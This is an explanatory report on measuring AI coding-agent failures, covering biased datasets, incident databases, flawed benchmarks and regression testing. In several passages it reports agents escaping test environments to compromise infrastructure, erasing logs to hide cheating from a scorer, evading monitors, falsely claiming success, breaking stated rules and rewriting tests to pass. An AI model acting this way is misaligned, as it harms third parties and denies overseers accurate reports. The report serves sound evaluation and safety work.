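The equal split yields by far the most failures to study, but it estimates the overall rate no better than a plain random sample, because its estimate depends heavily on the few failures found among the unflagged traces. If the team happened to find six of those instead of four, the estimate would rise from 6.8% to 8.7%.

Reweighting works only if every trace had a known, nonzero chance of selection. User reports don't meet this condition, because nobody knows how likely a given user is to report a given failure. Sessions that never reach the dataset had no chance of selection, so reweighting can't account for them.

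### Whose sessions researchers can read

Some of SWE-chat's missing sessions are of this kind, because a developer who throws away all of the agent's work never publishes the log. The captured sessions have a mean success score of 73.2 out of 100. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if uncaptured, abandoned sessions made up a share *a* of all sessions, and each scored zero, the mean would be 73.2 × (1 − *a*). The last column of the table replaces their zero with an invented score of 40.

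| Share of all sessions that users abandoned | Mean if these score 0 | Mean if these score 40 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.2 | 73.2 |
| 10% | 65.9 | 69.9 |
| 20% | 58.6 | 66.6 |
| 30% | 51.2 | 63.2 |

Zero is a harsh assumption, because some people leave once they have what they need. But nobody knows the true share, so the published mean is best treated as an upper limit.

The developers in SWE-chat also chose to take part, and they work on public projects. Baumann and colleagues can't tell which way this biases the results, because agents may do worse on a company's undocumented old code or better with its well-organised internal libraries. SWE-chat's size is a smaller problem than this bias. It has 18,000 sessions from 589 users, while *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a sample of GitHub Copilot traces from June 2026 with 13 million sessions from 3.2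 million users. A random sample of 18,000 Copilot sessions would be enough to estimate a failure rate to within one percentage point. Adding more volunteers to SWE-chat wouldn't achieve that, because they would still be self-selected.

The choice of population can affect a study's results more than anything else. Transluce found severe monitor evasion in 1.9% of SWE-chat sessions and 0.0% of its own sessions. Pooling the two would give about 1.1%, which describes neither group and would change with the proportion of sessions from each.

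Public data on real use covers coding agents far better than other kinds, because developers often publish their work while companies keep conversations with customer-service agents private. An agent that summarises contracts may fail unnoticed more often than a coding agent, since its users can't test the result by running it, but there is little public data to check this.

Even in published sessions, a developer may fix an agent's mistake without mentioning it. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their data leave out such fixes, and that some kinds of mistake are missing more often than others. People tend to complain when an agent breaks a rule or does too much, but they may quietly correct a small coding error in the editor.

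If developers object to some kinds of failure more readily than others, the ranking of failures could change. In editor sessions, broken constraints appear in 32.26% of episodes and faulty code in 22.89%. Faulty code would be the more common problem if developers were about 30% less likely to object to it than to a broken constraint, which is easy to believe. At the command line the shares are 49.49% and 8.49%, so developers would have to be about 83% less likely to object to faulty code, and the ranking is much less likely to be wrong.

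### Press attention and vendors' searches

Incident databases depend on what journalists find worth reporting. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) describes the cases in the AI Incident Database as likely to be surprising or controversial. Only a very small fraction of the incidents reported in the media reach the database, and nearly all of those come from reports in English. The AIAAIC database defines an incident as a single, sudden event, and *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) warns that gradual damage is unlikely to be recorded. An agent that wastes an hour of every developer's week would probably never get an entry, even though most of the episodes that Tang and colleagues studied led only to wasted effort and lost trust.

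Press coverage also favours well-known companies. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares incidents with the risks that companies disclose to the US securities regulator. OpenAI, which doesn't file such disclosures, is linked to more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet. The counts are weak evidence of whose systems are safer, because both companies have huge numbers of users and get a lot of press.

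Attention to failures also changes over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for AI insurance, predicts that public interest will bring in more reports but that routine failures will become less newsworthy. It says the second effect is probably much stronger, but offers no measurement.

The same proposal notes that the number of incidents a vendor discloses depends on how much it invests in detection. Suppose a vendor has 50 incidents a year and its routine checks find 10% of them. After a scandal, it searches its logs more thoroughly and finds 60%. Its disclosures rise from 5 to 30, and it now looks six times worse than a rival that has the same agents but still relies on routine checks. OpenAI's run of disclosures after the Hugging Face intrusion may partly reflect such a search.

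One disclosure can also dominate a total. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 2 matching incidents in 2024 and 12 in 2025, but their estimate of the conversations involved rose from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025. Nine of the 12 incidents were individual cases or safety tests, so nearly all of the increase must come from the other three, which summarise many cases. One of those three is based on a statement by OpenAI about its users.

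### Studying only the runs that failed

Researchers can introduce another bias by collecting only failed runs, because they then can't tell whether what they see also occurs in successful runs. In *Failure as a Process*, 72% of the failed runs and 74% of the successful ones contained a visible error signal, such as an error message. Someone who had read only the failed runs might build an alarm that goes off at any such signal. The alarm would be useless in that dataset, where 65% of the runs with a signal failed, compared with 66% of all runs. The failed and successful runs differed in whether the agent responded to the signal.

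Successful runs can also contain failures. In *AgentLens*, Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) looked for "lucky passes", runs that passed their tests by a poor route, among eight models' attempts at coding tasks from SWE-bench Verified. A program labelled each step as exploring, implementing, verifying or bookkeeping. It then merged several passing runs on the same task into a map of known routes to a solution, leaving out the run it was about to score. A run scored well if it covered the important parts of the map and moved forward without much backtracking or blind repetition.

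Of 1,136 passing runs, 122 (10.7%) fell below the cutoff:

| What the agent did | Runs | Share of lucky passes |
|---|---|---|
| Kept trying, without much order, until something passed | 42 | 34.4% |
| Made a partial fix that the tests did not expose | 41 | 33.6% |
| Made a quick fix and never checked it | 19 | 15.6% |
| Took a different but valid approach | 15 | 12.3% |
| Searched at great length without focus | 5 | 4.1% |

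The 41 partial fixes matter most here because they are arguably failures, yet a study that selects runs by test result would count them as successes. The 15 valid alternatives are harder to call lucky, since they scored badly at least partly because they differ from the other solutions. Without them, the share falls to 9.4%.

The 10.7% figure also depends on an arbitrary cutoff. Sahoo and colleagues took it from a pilot study, where that value best separated passing from failing runs on a related but different score. Their sample is also missing 253 passing runs. They scored only tasks with at least five passing runs, which excluded 13 tasks, but that rule can explain at most 52 of the missing runs.

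The differences between models are more convincing, because the same cutoff applied to all of them. Only 0.5% of Claude Opus 4.5's passes were lucky, compared with 18.7% for Opus 4.6 and 23.2% for GPT-4.1. GPT-4o had the lowest pass rate but ranked third for the quality of its passing runs. The order stayed the same on the 22 tasks that all eight models had solved, which suggests that GPT-4o did not rank third just because it solved only the easier tasks.

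### What biased data can support

A biased sample is still good evidence for some conclusions:

| Conclusion | Can a biased sample support it? | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| This failure mode exists | Yes | One verified case |
| It happened at least this many times | Yes | No duplicates or false reports |
| It has become more common within one source | Sometimes | The same users, usage and reporting habits |
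| It occurs in this share of all runs | No | A known chance of selection for every run |
| One vendor's agents fail more than another's | No | Equal chances of detection, and similar users and tasks |

Comparisons over time can work because a stable bias cancels out. If a dataset always captures 2% of wrong results, a fall from 8 recorded cases to 4 suggests that the true number fell from 400 to 200, and readers can infer that it halved without knowing the capture rate. Mengesha and colleagues prefer trends to absolute numbers for this reason. With counts this small, though, chance alone could produce such a fall.

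A source can also change while keeping its name, as SWE-chat did between its two releases. The remedy is to repeat the analysis on a part of the data that stayed more uniform. Tang and colleagues did something similar for their comparison of editors and the command line, which mixed two sources. In SpecStory, one of those sources, faulty code was still rarer at the command line than in editors, but its share at the command line was 11.65%, compared with 8.49% in the mixed data.

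Rankings are harder to correct, because the bias differs between vendors. Transluce warns against comparing models on its data, since each model worked on a different, non-random set of sessions. Leaving out abandoned sessions could also reverse a ranking. For example, one agent might average 75 in published sessions, with 30% of all its sessions abandoned, while a rival averages 70, with 10% abandoned. Counting abandoned sessions as zero lowers their means to 52.5 and 63.

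### Audits, overlapping sources and denominators

The most dependable remedy is to read some runs chosen at random, whether or not a user or an automatic check flagged them. Such an audit can also measure how many failures the other channels miss. If a team audits 1,000 runs and finds 68 failures, 4 of which users had reported, it can estimate that users report roughly 6% of failures. With so few cases, the true share could be anywhere from 2% to 14%, and the team would need separate figures for broken constraints and wrong results. An audit can't cover traces that the vendor has deleted.

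Capture-recapture estimates how many cases are missing by comparing two sources. Biologists use it to count animals: they tag and release one catch, then see how many tagged animals turn up in a second. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) gives the simplest formula, where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of cases in each source and m is the number in both:

total cases ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

If 60 failures appear in support tickets, 40 in an audit, and 12 in both, the estimated total is 200. The two sources together contain 88 distinct failures, so about 112 are in neither.

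The formula assumes that the sources are independent and that every case is equally likely to be caught. Agent failures rarely meet the second condition. If a second, independent source with the same chances of catching each kind of failure is added to the first example, each source records 26 of the 500 failures on average. The two sources share about 3.2 broken constraints (100 × 0.18²) but only 0.16 wrong results (400 × 0.02²). The estimate is therefore 26 × 26 / 3.4, or about 200, instead of 500. Estimating the two kinds separately would fix this in principle, but the sources will usually have no wrong results in common, and the formula then divides by zero.

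The sources may also not be independent. The AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor both rely on the press, so a famous case tends to appear in both, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate of the total too low. If people who file a GitHub issue don't also post on Reddit, the overlap is too small and the estimate too high. Using more sources helps. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) puts the minimum for inspections of software documents at four inspectors.

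Another option is to count repeats within one source. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, divide the number of defects that appear exactly once by the total number of recorded encounters. If 200 encounters include 14 defects seen only once, the result is 7%, which they treat as a cautious upper bound on the chance that a user encounters an undiscovered defect. Their model counts only encounters with defects, so the 7% applies to the next recorded failure, not the next run. It is also an upper bound only on average. In their simulation of 20 equally common defects and 25 encounters, the estimate fell below the true value 47% of the time. The method needs a record of every encounter, so it can't use a bug list from which duplicates have been removed, and it misses failures that users never notice.

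Anyone who publishes a count of failures should say how much use produced it. The choice of denominator can change the result. In Tang and colleagues' data, editors had 2.6 times as many episodes per user message as the command line. Command-line sessions contain more messages, so the ratio per session is only 1.25 (about 0.85 episodes against 0.68). A developer deciding how closely to watch each request needs the per-message comparison, while the per-session comparison is more useful to a company estimating how many sessions will need repair.

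Mengesha and colleagues suggest writing the question down before counting, in the form "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?" For the shop, the question could be "Among coding sessions in which the developer sets a rule, in how many does the agent break it each month?" They recommend giving no estimate if the plausible answers span more than a factor of 100 or experts can't agree on a range.

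## Why failures on benchmarks differ from failures in use

A benchmark's makers choose the tasks, record every run and know how many runs there were, so the failure rate is dependable, but only for those tasks, scoring and software. Everyday use differs in all three, and it also involves users, who phrase their requests differently and react to what the agent does.

### The work that benchmarks cover

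Most agent benchmarks test programming. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) matched tasks from 43 benchmarks to the occupations and skills in a US government database. GPT-5 matched about 10,000 of the 72,342 tasks, and its agreement with two human annotators was about 90% on a sample of 90.

The benchmarks concentrate overwhelmingly on computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of US employment. Some other fields also consist mostly of computer work but get very little attention:

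| Field | Share of its work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Law | 70% | 0.3% |

Wang and colleagues suggest that benchmark makers prefer work with clear instructions and easily verified results. That preference limits which failures a benchmark can reveal. A manager's request often has no single right answer, and a mistake in a contract may not matter for years, so both are hard to test automatically.

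Benchmarks cover skills just as unevenly. Most tasks involve finding information and working with computers, and very few involve dealing with other people. In the traces that Wang and colleagues collected, agents struggled to coordinate with others even on fairly simple tasks, so benchmarks may miss many failures of this kind.

Employment is a debatable basis for comparison, though, because people use agents more in some jobs than in others. Comparing benchmarks with the tasks people actually give agents would probably have shown a smaller mismatch, since programming is one of the main uses.

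### What people leave out of their requests

Even in programming, benchmarks present tasks to the agent in an unusual form. SWE-bench, a widely used family of coding benchmarks, takes its tasks from issues, which are problem reports and feature requests that people file with open-source projects. The agent receives the text of an issue and the code as it was before the fix, and hidden tests check the agent's change. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems that engineers screened for faults. SWE-bench Pro has harder problems from larger projects.

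In *RealSWE*, Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) compared these benchmark issues with what users write to coding agents. They took the first request from each session in an early release of SWE-chat and kept the 718 that users had written themselves and that asked for software work. Of these requests, 88% stated only the problem or the feature the user wanted, sometimes with a minor detail such as a link, compared with 7% of the benchmark issues.

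The researchers then had GPT-5.4 split 381 benchmark issues into parts, such as the desired behaviour and the steps to reproduce a bug, and rewrite them in the casual style of real requests. The code and the tests stayed the same, so a consistent change in the score had to come from the request. Seven models attempted each task three times with the original issue and three times with a realistic request. All seven did worse with realistic requests, by 4.0 to 8.0 percentage points. Four of the models also attempted versions that showed which missing information mattered:

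| Change to the request | Models | Average change in tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic request, all tasks | 7 | −6.4 points |
| Realistic request, bug fixes | 7 | −9.1 points |
| Realistic request, new features | 7 | −3.7 points |
| Casual wording only, bug fixes | 4 | 0.0 points |
| Casual wording only, new features | 4 | −1.8 points |
| Bug fixes without reproduction steps, software versions and extra details | 4 | −1.8 points |
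| Bug fixes that also omit the desired behaviour | 4 | A further −8.0 points |
| New features without the reason for wanting them | 4 | −3.4 points |

Short requests therefore hurt mainly when they don't say what the software should do instead. The models' ranking also changed, with MiMo V2.5 Pro rising from fourth to second.

Part of the drop may come from the scoring. If a user writes only that a server crashes on empty input, an agent could reasonably make the server return an empty result or an error message, but the hidden tests may accept only one of these. In use, the developer would ask for the other version, so a task that the benchmark counts as failed would instead be corrected.

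The drop may also be larger than it would be for SWE-bench as a whole. Kim and colleagues could use only issues that contained every type of information, about a third of the total, and these had the most information to remove. They also didn't test the strongest current models, which might infer more from the code.

### A fixed goal and no user

Most benchmark tasks have a fixed goal and end when the agent stops, and the agents in *RealSWE* had nobody to ask about missing information. In use, people change their minds after seeing a first version, and they often push back. SWE-chat records pushback in nearly half of its Claude Code turns.

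Someone who objects to what an agent is doing reveals a failure and can also limit the damage. If the shop's developer had been watching, she could have stopped the migration before it ran. On a benchmark, the same agent would have finished the migration and passed the test, and nobody would have had a reason to open the trace.

Broken constraints, the most common failure Tang and colleagues found in real sessions, can also occur only when someone has set a constraint. The categories that Kim and colleagues based on GitHub's issue templates cover the problem, the desired behaviour and the circumstances of a bug, but there is no separate category for limits on how to do the work. A benchmark built from such issues will rarely test whether an agent obeys an instruction not to change a schema.

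An agent's false report also has different consequences when there is no user. On SWE-bench, the score depends only on the tests, whatever the agent claims, while in use a developer may rely on the claim and commit the code. A user who can check the result may also make false claims rarer, as in Advani's telecom runs.

An agent tested without a user can look less capable than it is. It gets one attempt, whereas a human developer usually submits a change, reads the comments and revises it. In some benchmark failures, the agent would probably have succeeded if a user had sent it one short message.

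### Tests that pass code people would reject

The score can also miss failures that a person would notice. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, and its code passed the hidden tests in 38% of runs. METR's researchers then read 15 of its submissions, including four that had passed, and judged that none was ready to go into the project. All four passing submissions lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and in one the main function was still wrong. The researchers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair a passing submission, about a third of the time the original developers had spent on such a task.

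That study was small, the model it tested is now old, and METR's own staff judged the code. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers (the people who decide which changes a project accepts) reviewed 296 changes written by five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers weren't told whether a person or a model had written each change.

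The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had already accepted, and would have accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divides every acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model whose changes the maintainers accept on 34% of tasks gets a score of 50%. With this adjustment, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the tests, and the maintainers would not have accepted roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

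Some of the rejected changes only had poor style or ignored the project's standards, but others didn't solve the problem or broke other code. The reasons for rejection also varied between models, which a single score doesn't show. The maintainers' acceptance rate was only slightly higher for Claude Opus 4 than for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of the failures shifted from failed tests to poor code quality alone.

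METR doesn't conclude that agents can't write acceptable code, because the agents had no chance to respond to comments and better instructions might fix many of the problems. The study covers three of the benchmark's 12 projects, and the maintainers worked without their usual automatic checks. The maintainers' standards are also higher than many users need, so the shop's developer might keep code that a large open-source project would reject.

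### Tests that reject correct code

Benchmarks can also record failures that aren't the agent's fault. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4%:

| Fault | Share of audited problems | Example |
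|---|---|---|
| The tests require a detail that the issue doesn't mention | 35.5% | The tests look for a function named `get_annotation`, so a correct fix with another name fails |
| The tests check for additional work | 18.8% | The issue describes one bug in a mathematical function, but the tests cover three |
| Other faults | 5.1% | – |

The 59.4% applies only to problems that a model had trouble solving. It amounts to about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the full 500, although the problems that OpenAI didn't audit may have faults too. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which leaves only about 95 problems unsolved, so a catalogue of failures from the best model's runs could consist largely of faults in the benchmark.

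METR's maintainers found much less evidence than OpenAI did of tests rejecting acceptable changes. They reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and would have accepted a change for only one of those issues. The two results are compatible, because OpenAI chose problems that a fairly strong model struggled with, while METR's study included weaker models that also fail sound problems. As models improve, they solve more of the sound problems, so faulty ones make up a growing share of the problems they still fail.

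Old problems can also hide failures, because a model may have seen the answers in training. OpenAI found that models from three companies, including its own, could recall details of some of the original fixes for problems in *SWE-bench Verified*, in some cases word for word. A model that remembers a fix may pass a problem it couldn't have solved in a private codebase. Epoch AI's page on the benchmark now labels it "Flawed".

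OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement in February but withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. The evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after some models copied solutions from the projects' version histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, which describes an independent audit of the whole set, reports that 15 to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable. The lower figure may reflect a stricter definition, since a task can be misleading without being unsolvable.

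### The harness and the systems within reach

The software around a model can affect its behavior as much as the task does. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI built a test of how often its models try to compromise infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. OpenAI reports that this tendency "can drop over 100x" with the production ChatGPT harness and system prompt (the model's standing instructions).

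The evidence for this result is thin. A later passage in the same report names a different harness, Codex, and calls the experiments preliminary. The report doesn't give the rates or the number of runs, and "can drop" may describe the best case. The harness and the instructions also changed together, so it is unclear which caused the drop.

A failure that is a hundred times rarer in use than in testing could still occur many times in a popular product. If agents failed this way in 1% of 10,000 test runs and 0.01% of 10 million runs in use, there would be 100 cases in testing and 1,000 in use.

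Test conditions can also provoke failures. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had solved, and some of those may be impossible. The unsolved tasks make up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Agents were also more likely to join the board when they were allowed more reasoning, and OpenAI had allowed some of them far more than its products do. An agent in ordinary use will also encounter impossible tasks, but it will usually have less time to look for a way around them, and a user may tell it to stop.

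In other cases, a benchmark is safer than real use. Coding benchmarks usually run in containers, isolated environments that the tester can discard. An agent that deletes a database there does no lasting harm, and its score may not change. A test that contains no token like the one the PocketOS agent found can't show whether an agent would use one.

### Agents that expect a test

An agent may also act differently because it infers that it is being tested. In one trace from OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.2 wrote, "Hidden tests will check new behavior." The tests for that problem required a setting called `edit_only`, which wasn't explicitly requested in the issue, and the model recalled it from the software's release notes. Adding the setting helps an agent pass the benchmark, but a user who hadn't asked for it might complain.

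The Hugging Face case is stronger evidence because the agents' interest in the scorer, which Wijk and colleagues considered their main motive, led to real harm. Without a scorer, the agents would have lacked this reason to attack. OpenAI adds that agents tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to hide their cheating from the scorer, but it found little evidence that they were trying to deceive human reviewers.

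A more familiar worry is that a model will behave better when it suspects a test, and that some failures will therefore first appear in use. Neither of these cases shows this happening. Researchers would have to run the same tasks with and without signs of a test and compare the failure rates to measure the effect in either direction. Searching traces for remarks about tests, as UK AISI's scanners do, can't replace this comparison, because a model might recognise a test without mentioning it.

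### What benchmarks do better

Researchers can still use benchmarks to isolate causes of failure that they can't separate in records of real use. Kim and colleagues could measure the effect of leaving a detail out of a request because they kept the task, the code and the tests the same. In real sessions, people who write short requests may also have easier tasks or different projects, so a difference in failure rates between short and long requests could come from any of these.

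The same kind of control also lets researchers compare agents. *What Resolve Rate Hides* (Shu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,500 runs on SWE-bench Verified from five combinations of three harnesses and three models. Some combinations share a harness and others share a model, which helps to separate the effects of the two. The original fixes show which code needed to change, so the researchers could record when each agent first reached it. They found that successful and failed runs differed little in which files they chose, but differed more in which functions they chose within those files. Because the tests have faults, some of the runs counted as failures may contain correct code.

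Traces also show differences between successful runs that receive the same score. On one task, Claude Code with Opus 4.6 passed in 10 steps with no failed actions. OpenCode, another harness, also passed with the model GLM-5, but it needed 49 steps and had repeated failures along the way.

Benchmark runs can also be repeated, whereas a user's session happens only once. OpenAI could pick out suspicious problems because it had run o3 on each one 64 times. A developer can also run a benchmark before any customer uses the model. The model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so the tests exposed its behaviour before it could reach customers, but they did not prevent harm to another company.

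### Failures in both settings and in one only

Several failure modes appear in both settings, although benchmarks don't always count them:

| Failure mode | On benchmarks | In use |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking a stated rule | Found, including in runs that passed | Found in coding sessions |
| Claiming success falsely | Found in coding and customer service | Found in coding sessions |
| Writing faulty code | Found | Found, though developers may repair it without comment |
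| Damaging systems outside the task | Found when agents escaped their test environment | Found when agents had access to live systems |
| Writing code that works but that reviewers reject | Found by people who read the code; tests miss it | Likely, but the standard varies between projects |
| Misreading a vague request | Hard to observe, because most requests are detailed | Found in coding sessions |
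| Searching for the benchmark's answers | Found | No direct equivalent, though some agents weaken checks on their work |

The failures in the last two rows come closest to occurring in only one setting. Misread requests are rare on benchmarks at least partly because the issues are so detailed, and *RealSWE* suggests that misreadings would become more common if the issues were shorter. An agent can search for answers only if the benchmark has them, but the shop's agent could do something similar by rewriting a failing test to expect the wrong price.

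The table can't show whether a failure is more common on benchmarks or in real use, because the studies behind it used different agents and definitions. A fair comparison would apply one codebook to benchmark runs and real sessions from the same model and harness. The codebook would have to define each failure by what the agent did, since failures defined by a user's objection couldn't be identified on a benchmark without users.

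## Turning a discovered failure into a test or a training signal

A team that finds a failure in real use can turn it into a regression test, a small test that the team runs on every later version of the agent. The test has the controlled conditions of a benchmark, but its task comes from a real user.

### Which failures deserve a test

Many failures need only a fix, not a test. *AI Evals* advises teams to fix plain bugs immediately and add missing instructions before building any check, because models often violate preferences that nobody stated. One more line of instructions might have stopped the shop's agent from renaming three functions unasked. The migration is a better candidate for a test because the developer had already forbidden it.

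Cost matters too. A check written in code is cheap to build and run, but a model judge needs at least 100 labelled examples and weekly upkeep, so Husain and Shankar reserve judges for failures that persist after simple fixes. Anthropic's *Continuous evals in CI* is stricter about incidents in a live product. The team responsible for each incident writes a test for it, and the test stays in the suite. (CI, or continuous integration, means the automatic checks that run when someone changes a project's code.)

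The two sources disagree about writing tests before a failure occurs. Anthropic recommends writing them for planned abilities the agent doesn't have yet, so that a team can quickly see what a new model makes possible. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Should I practice eval-driven development?*, generally advise against this, because nobody can predict all the ways a model will fail. They make an exception for known constraints, such as never mentioning competitors. A ban on schema changes is such a constraint, so on either view the shop's developer could have written her test before the agent broke the rule.

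### From the shop's trace to a test

The developer starts by cutting the project down to the smallest version in which the agent still runs the migration. She removes one part at a time, reruns the agent and leaves the part out if the failure still occurs. If the agent runs the migration only 40% of the time, a single run without the failure is weak evidence that the removed part was needed, so she repeats each step several times. If she cuts so much that the query is the only file left, the agent may repair it only because there is nothing else to change.

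She then saves the code as it was before the run and gives each attempt a fresh database, so that every attempt starts from the same state. Anthropic found that Claude gained an unfair advantage on some internal tests by reading the version history left by earlier attempts. Anthropic describes a CI setup in which a script copies the old code into a temporary folder, deletes the checks so the agent can't find them, and adds the current instructions. The shop's agent must still be able to run a migration, because otherwise the test could never detect one.

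| Part of the test | In the shop | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The developer's original words | A clearer request than the one that led to the failure |
| Code checks | The invoice shows 19.99; no command altered the schema; no existing test lost a line | Fixing nothing; the migration; rewriting the test to expect 19 |
| Model judge | The final report mentions every change outside the query | A misleading report |
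| Reference solution | Dividing by 100.0 passes every check | An impossible task |
| Opposite case | A request to add a column for discount codes | An agent that refuses every migration |

Anthropic recommends grading what the agent produced, not the path it took, because agents often find valid solutions that a test's author didn't expect. The schema check needs to be an exception because if the agent changes the column and later changes it back, the final schema looks untouched, but other programs that share the database may have failed in between. So the developer searches the trace for commands that alter the schema. She needs a model judge only for the report, since an agent can mention a migration in many different ways.

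She should also run the migration by hand and confirm that the test fails. Anthropic warns that if a strong model never passes a task in many attempts, the task is probably broken. Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark about reproducing research results, partly because the grader rejected "96.12" when it expected "96.124991…". It scored 95% after such faults were corrected and it was run in a less restrictive harness.

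Without the opposite case, an agent could pass by refusing all migrations. Anthropic had a similar problem with web search. A suite that only tests whether Claude searches when it should can produce a model that searches for almost everything, so the team added questions Claude should answer from memory, such as who founded Apple.

The developer now runs the test whenever the model, the harness or the instructions change. Anthropic gives an invented example in which the instructions for an insurer's coding agent include a line forbidding it to log full responses from the claims system. Someone deletes the line to shorten the instructions, believing another safeguard makes it redundant. But that safeguard catches only fields tagged as personal, and the agent logs an untagged note containing a customer's name and phone number. The regression test fails, and the line goes back in before the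 change takes effect.

### How many times to run it

An agent may pass a test on one run and fail it on the next. If it passes each run independently with probability p, it passes n runs in a row with probability pⁿ. A version of the agent that passes 60% of runs will pass five in a row about 8% of the time (0.6⁵), and one that passes 90% will do so about 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

If the shop's agent runs the migration in one run out of ten, it is more likely than not that five runs in a row will all be clean. A developer who rewrites the instructions and then sees five clean runs can't conclude that she has fixed the failure, unless it used to occur much more often. She should measure how often the agent fails before she changes anything.

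Seeing at least one failure with 95% probability takes 6 runs if a version passes 60% of the time, 29 if it passes 90%, and 299 if it passes 99%.

Requiring every run to pass also rejects many good versions. The table shows how often a version would be accepted under four rules:

| Rule | True pass rate 60% | True pass rate 90% | True pass rate 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pass in 1 run | 60% | 90% | 99% |
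| 5 passes in 5 runs | 8% | 59% | 95% |
| At least 8 passes in 10 runs | 17% | 93% | Over 99.9% |
| At least 16 passes in 20 runs | 5% | 96% | Over 99.9% |

Suppose a developer considers a 90% pass rate acceptable and a 60% pass rate unacceptable. Requiring five passes in five runs would reject a version with a 90% pass rate 41% of the time. Requiring 16 passes in 20 runs would reject that version only about 5% of the time, and would accept a version with a 60% pass rate about as rarely, but it takes four times as many runs. The threshold should also depend on how much damage a failure does. A few failures in 20 runs may be tolerable if the agent only renames functions, but one deleted production database should stop a release. Even 20 runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%.

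The same arithmetic applies to a whole suite. If an agent has a 98% chance of passing each of 40 tests, it passes all of them only 45% of the time, so requiring a perfect result would block more than half of all harmless changes. Anthropic's example does require one, but Anthropic notes that a suite of 20 to 50 tests may use a lower threshold. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* recommends tracking the overall pass rate over time, so that normal variation doesn't halt development. This method detects large changes in the pass rate more easily than small ones. A team needs about 200 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 80%. The overall rate can also hide a serious change, because it drops by only 2.5 points when one test in 40 goes from always passing to always failing.

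### Tests built from real sessions

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) automated much of this work in *SWE-Together*, turning recorded coding sessions into executable tasks. They started with 11,260 sessions from four public collections, including SWE-chat. Fixed rules removed sessions that had too little interaction, no code changes or no identifiable project, and a model then rejected those that depended on private credentials or live services. For the remaining sessions, an agent rebuilt the project in an isolated environment and wrote the checks. Only 109 sessions, about 1%, became tasks.

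A model plays the user, because replaying the original user's messages might correct a mistake the new agent hasn't made. After each of the agent's turns, the model either stays silent or sends a message, based on what the original user wanted and when they intervened. It can't interrupt a turn, so it couldn't have stopped the shop's migration halfway.

To score the result, a model judge first turns the recorded session into a weighted list of goals, which is the same for every agent. A run passes if it scores at least 0.85 out of 1 on these goals.

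Wu and colleagues tested the simulated user by showing four annotators pairs of conversations, one with the real user and one with the simulated user. The annotators mistook the simulated user for the real one in 46% of 312 judgments, which is close to chance. But the simulated user left out parts of the original requests. It scored only 0.71 to 0.74 out of 1, depending on the agent, on the researchers' own measure of how completely it repeated them.

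They also scored the code changes from the original sessions, and only 73 of 93 passed. About 35% of the unmet goals were about the process, such as explaining a change to the user, which a code change alone can't show. These goals count against every agent too, so some of the failures on this benchmark come from the scoring. A team whose reference solution fails should correct the goals before using the test.

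The results also show why an average pass rate isn't enough to judge reliability. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 63% of its runs and passed both attempts on 52% of the tasks. If it had been equally likely to pass every task, it would have passed both on only about 40% (0.63²). Instead, it solves some tasks fairly reliably and nearly always fails others.

### Testing an explanation with new tasks

A regression test shows whether a failure returns in one setting, but not whether the team has understood it. *ProbeAgent* tests the proposed explanation for a failure. Suppose an agent analyses a spreadsheet but stops without saving the required report, and the proposed explanation is that it forgets to deliver files after a computation. The system builds "sibling" tasks that still require a file after a computation but differ in other ways, such as using a database instead of a spreadsheet. If there are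 at least three siblings and the same error recurs in at least two-thirds of them, the system classifies it as a recurring behaviour of the agent.

The researchers started from 14 benchmark tasks and ran 22 combinations of model and harness. They collected 1,244 explained failures, which a model condensed into 536 descriptions of failure modes. Each description covers only about two failures on average, so many of the modes are very narrow.

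Each new task has to pass three checks before an agent attempts it. First, a reference solution must succeed and doing nothing must fail. Second, the code that checks the result must be open to inspection. Third, a separate model reviews the task for shortcuts and missing instructions. In 1,451 rounds of building tasks, the first check rejected 349 candidates, and the reviewer rejected another 638 that had passed the first check. The reviewer most often found a shortcut that let an agent pass without doing the intended work. The shop's developer should look for such shortcuts too, since a reference solution doesn't show what else would pass.

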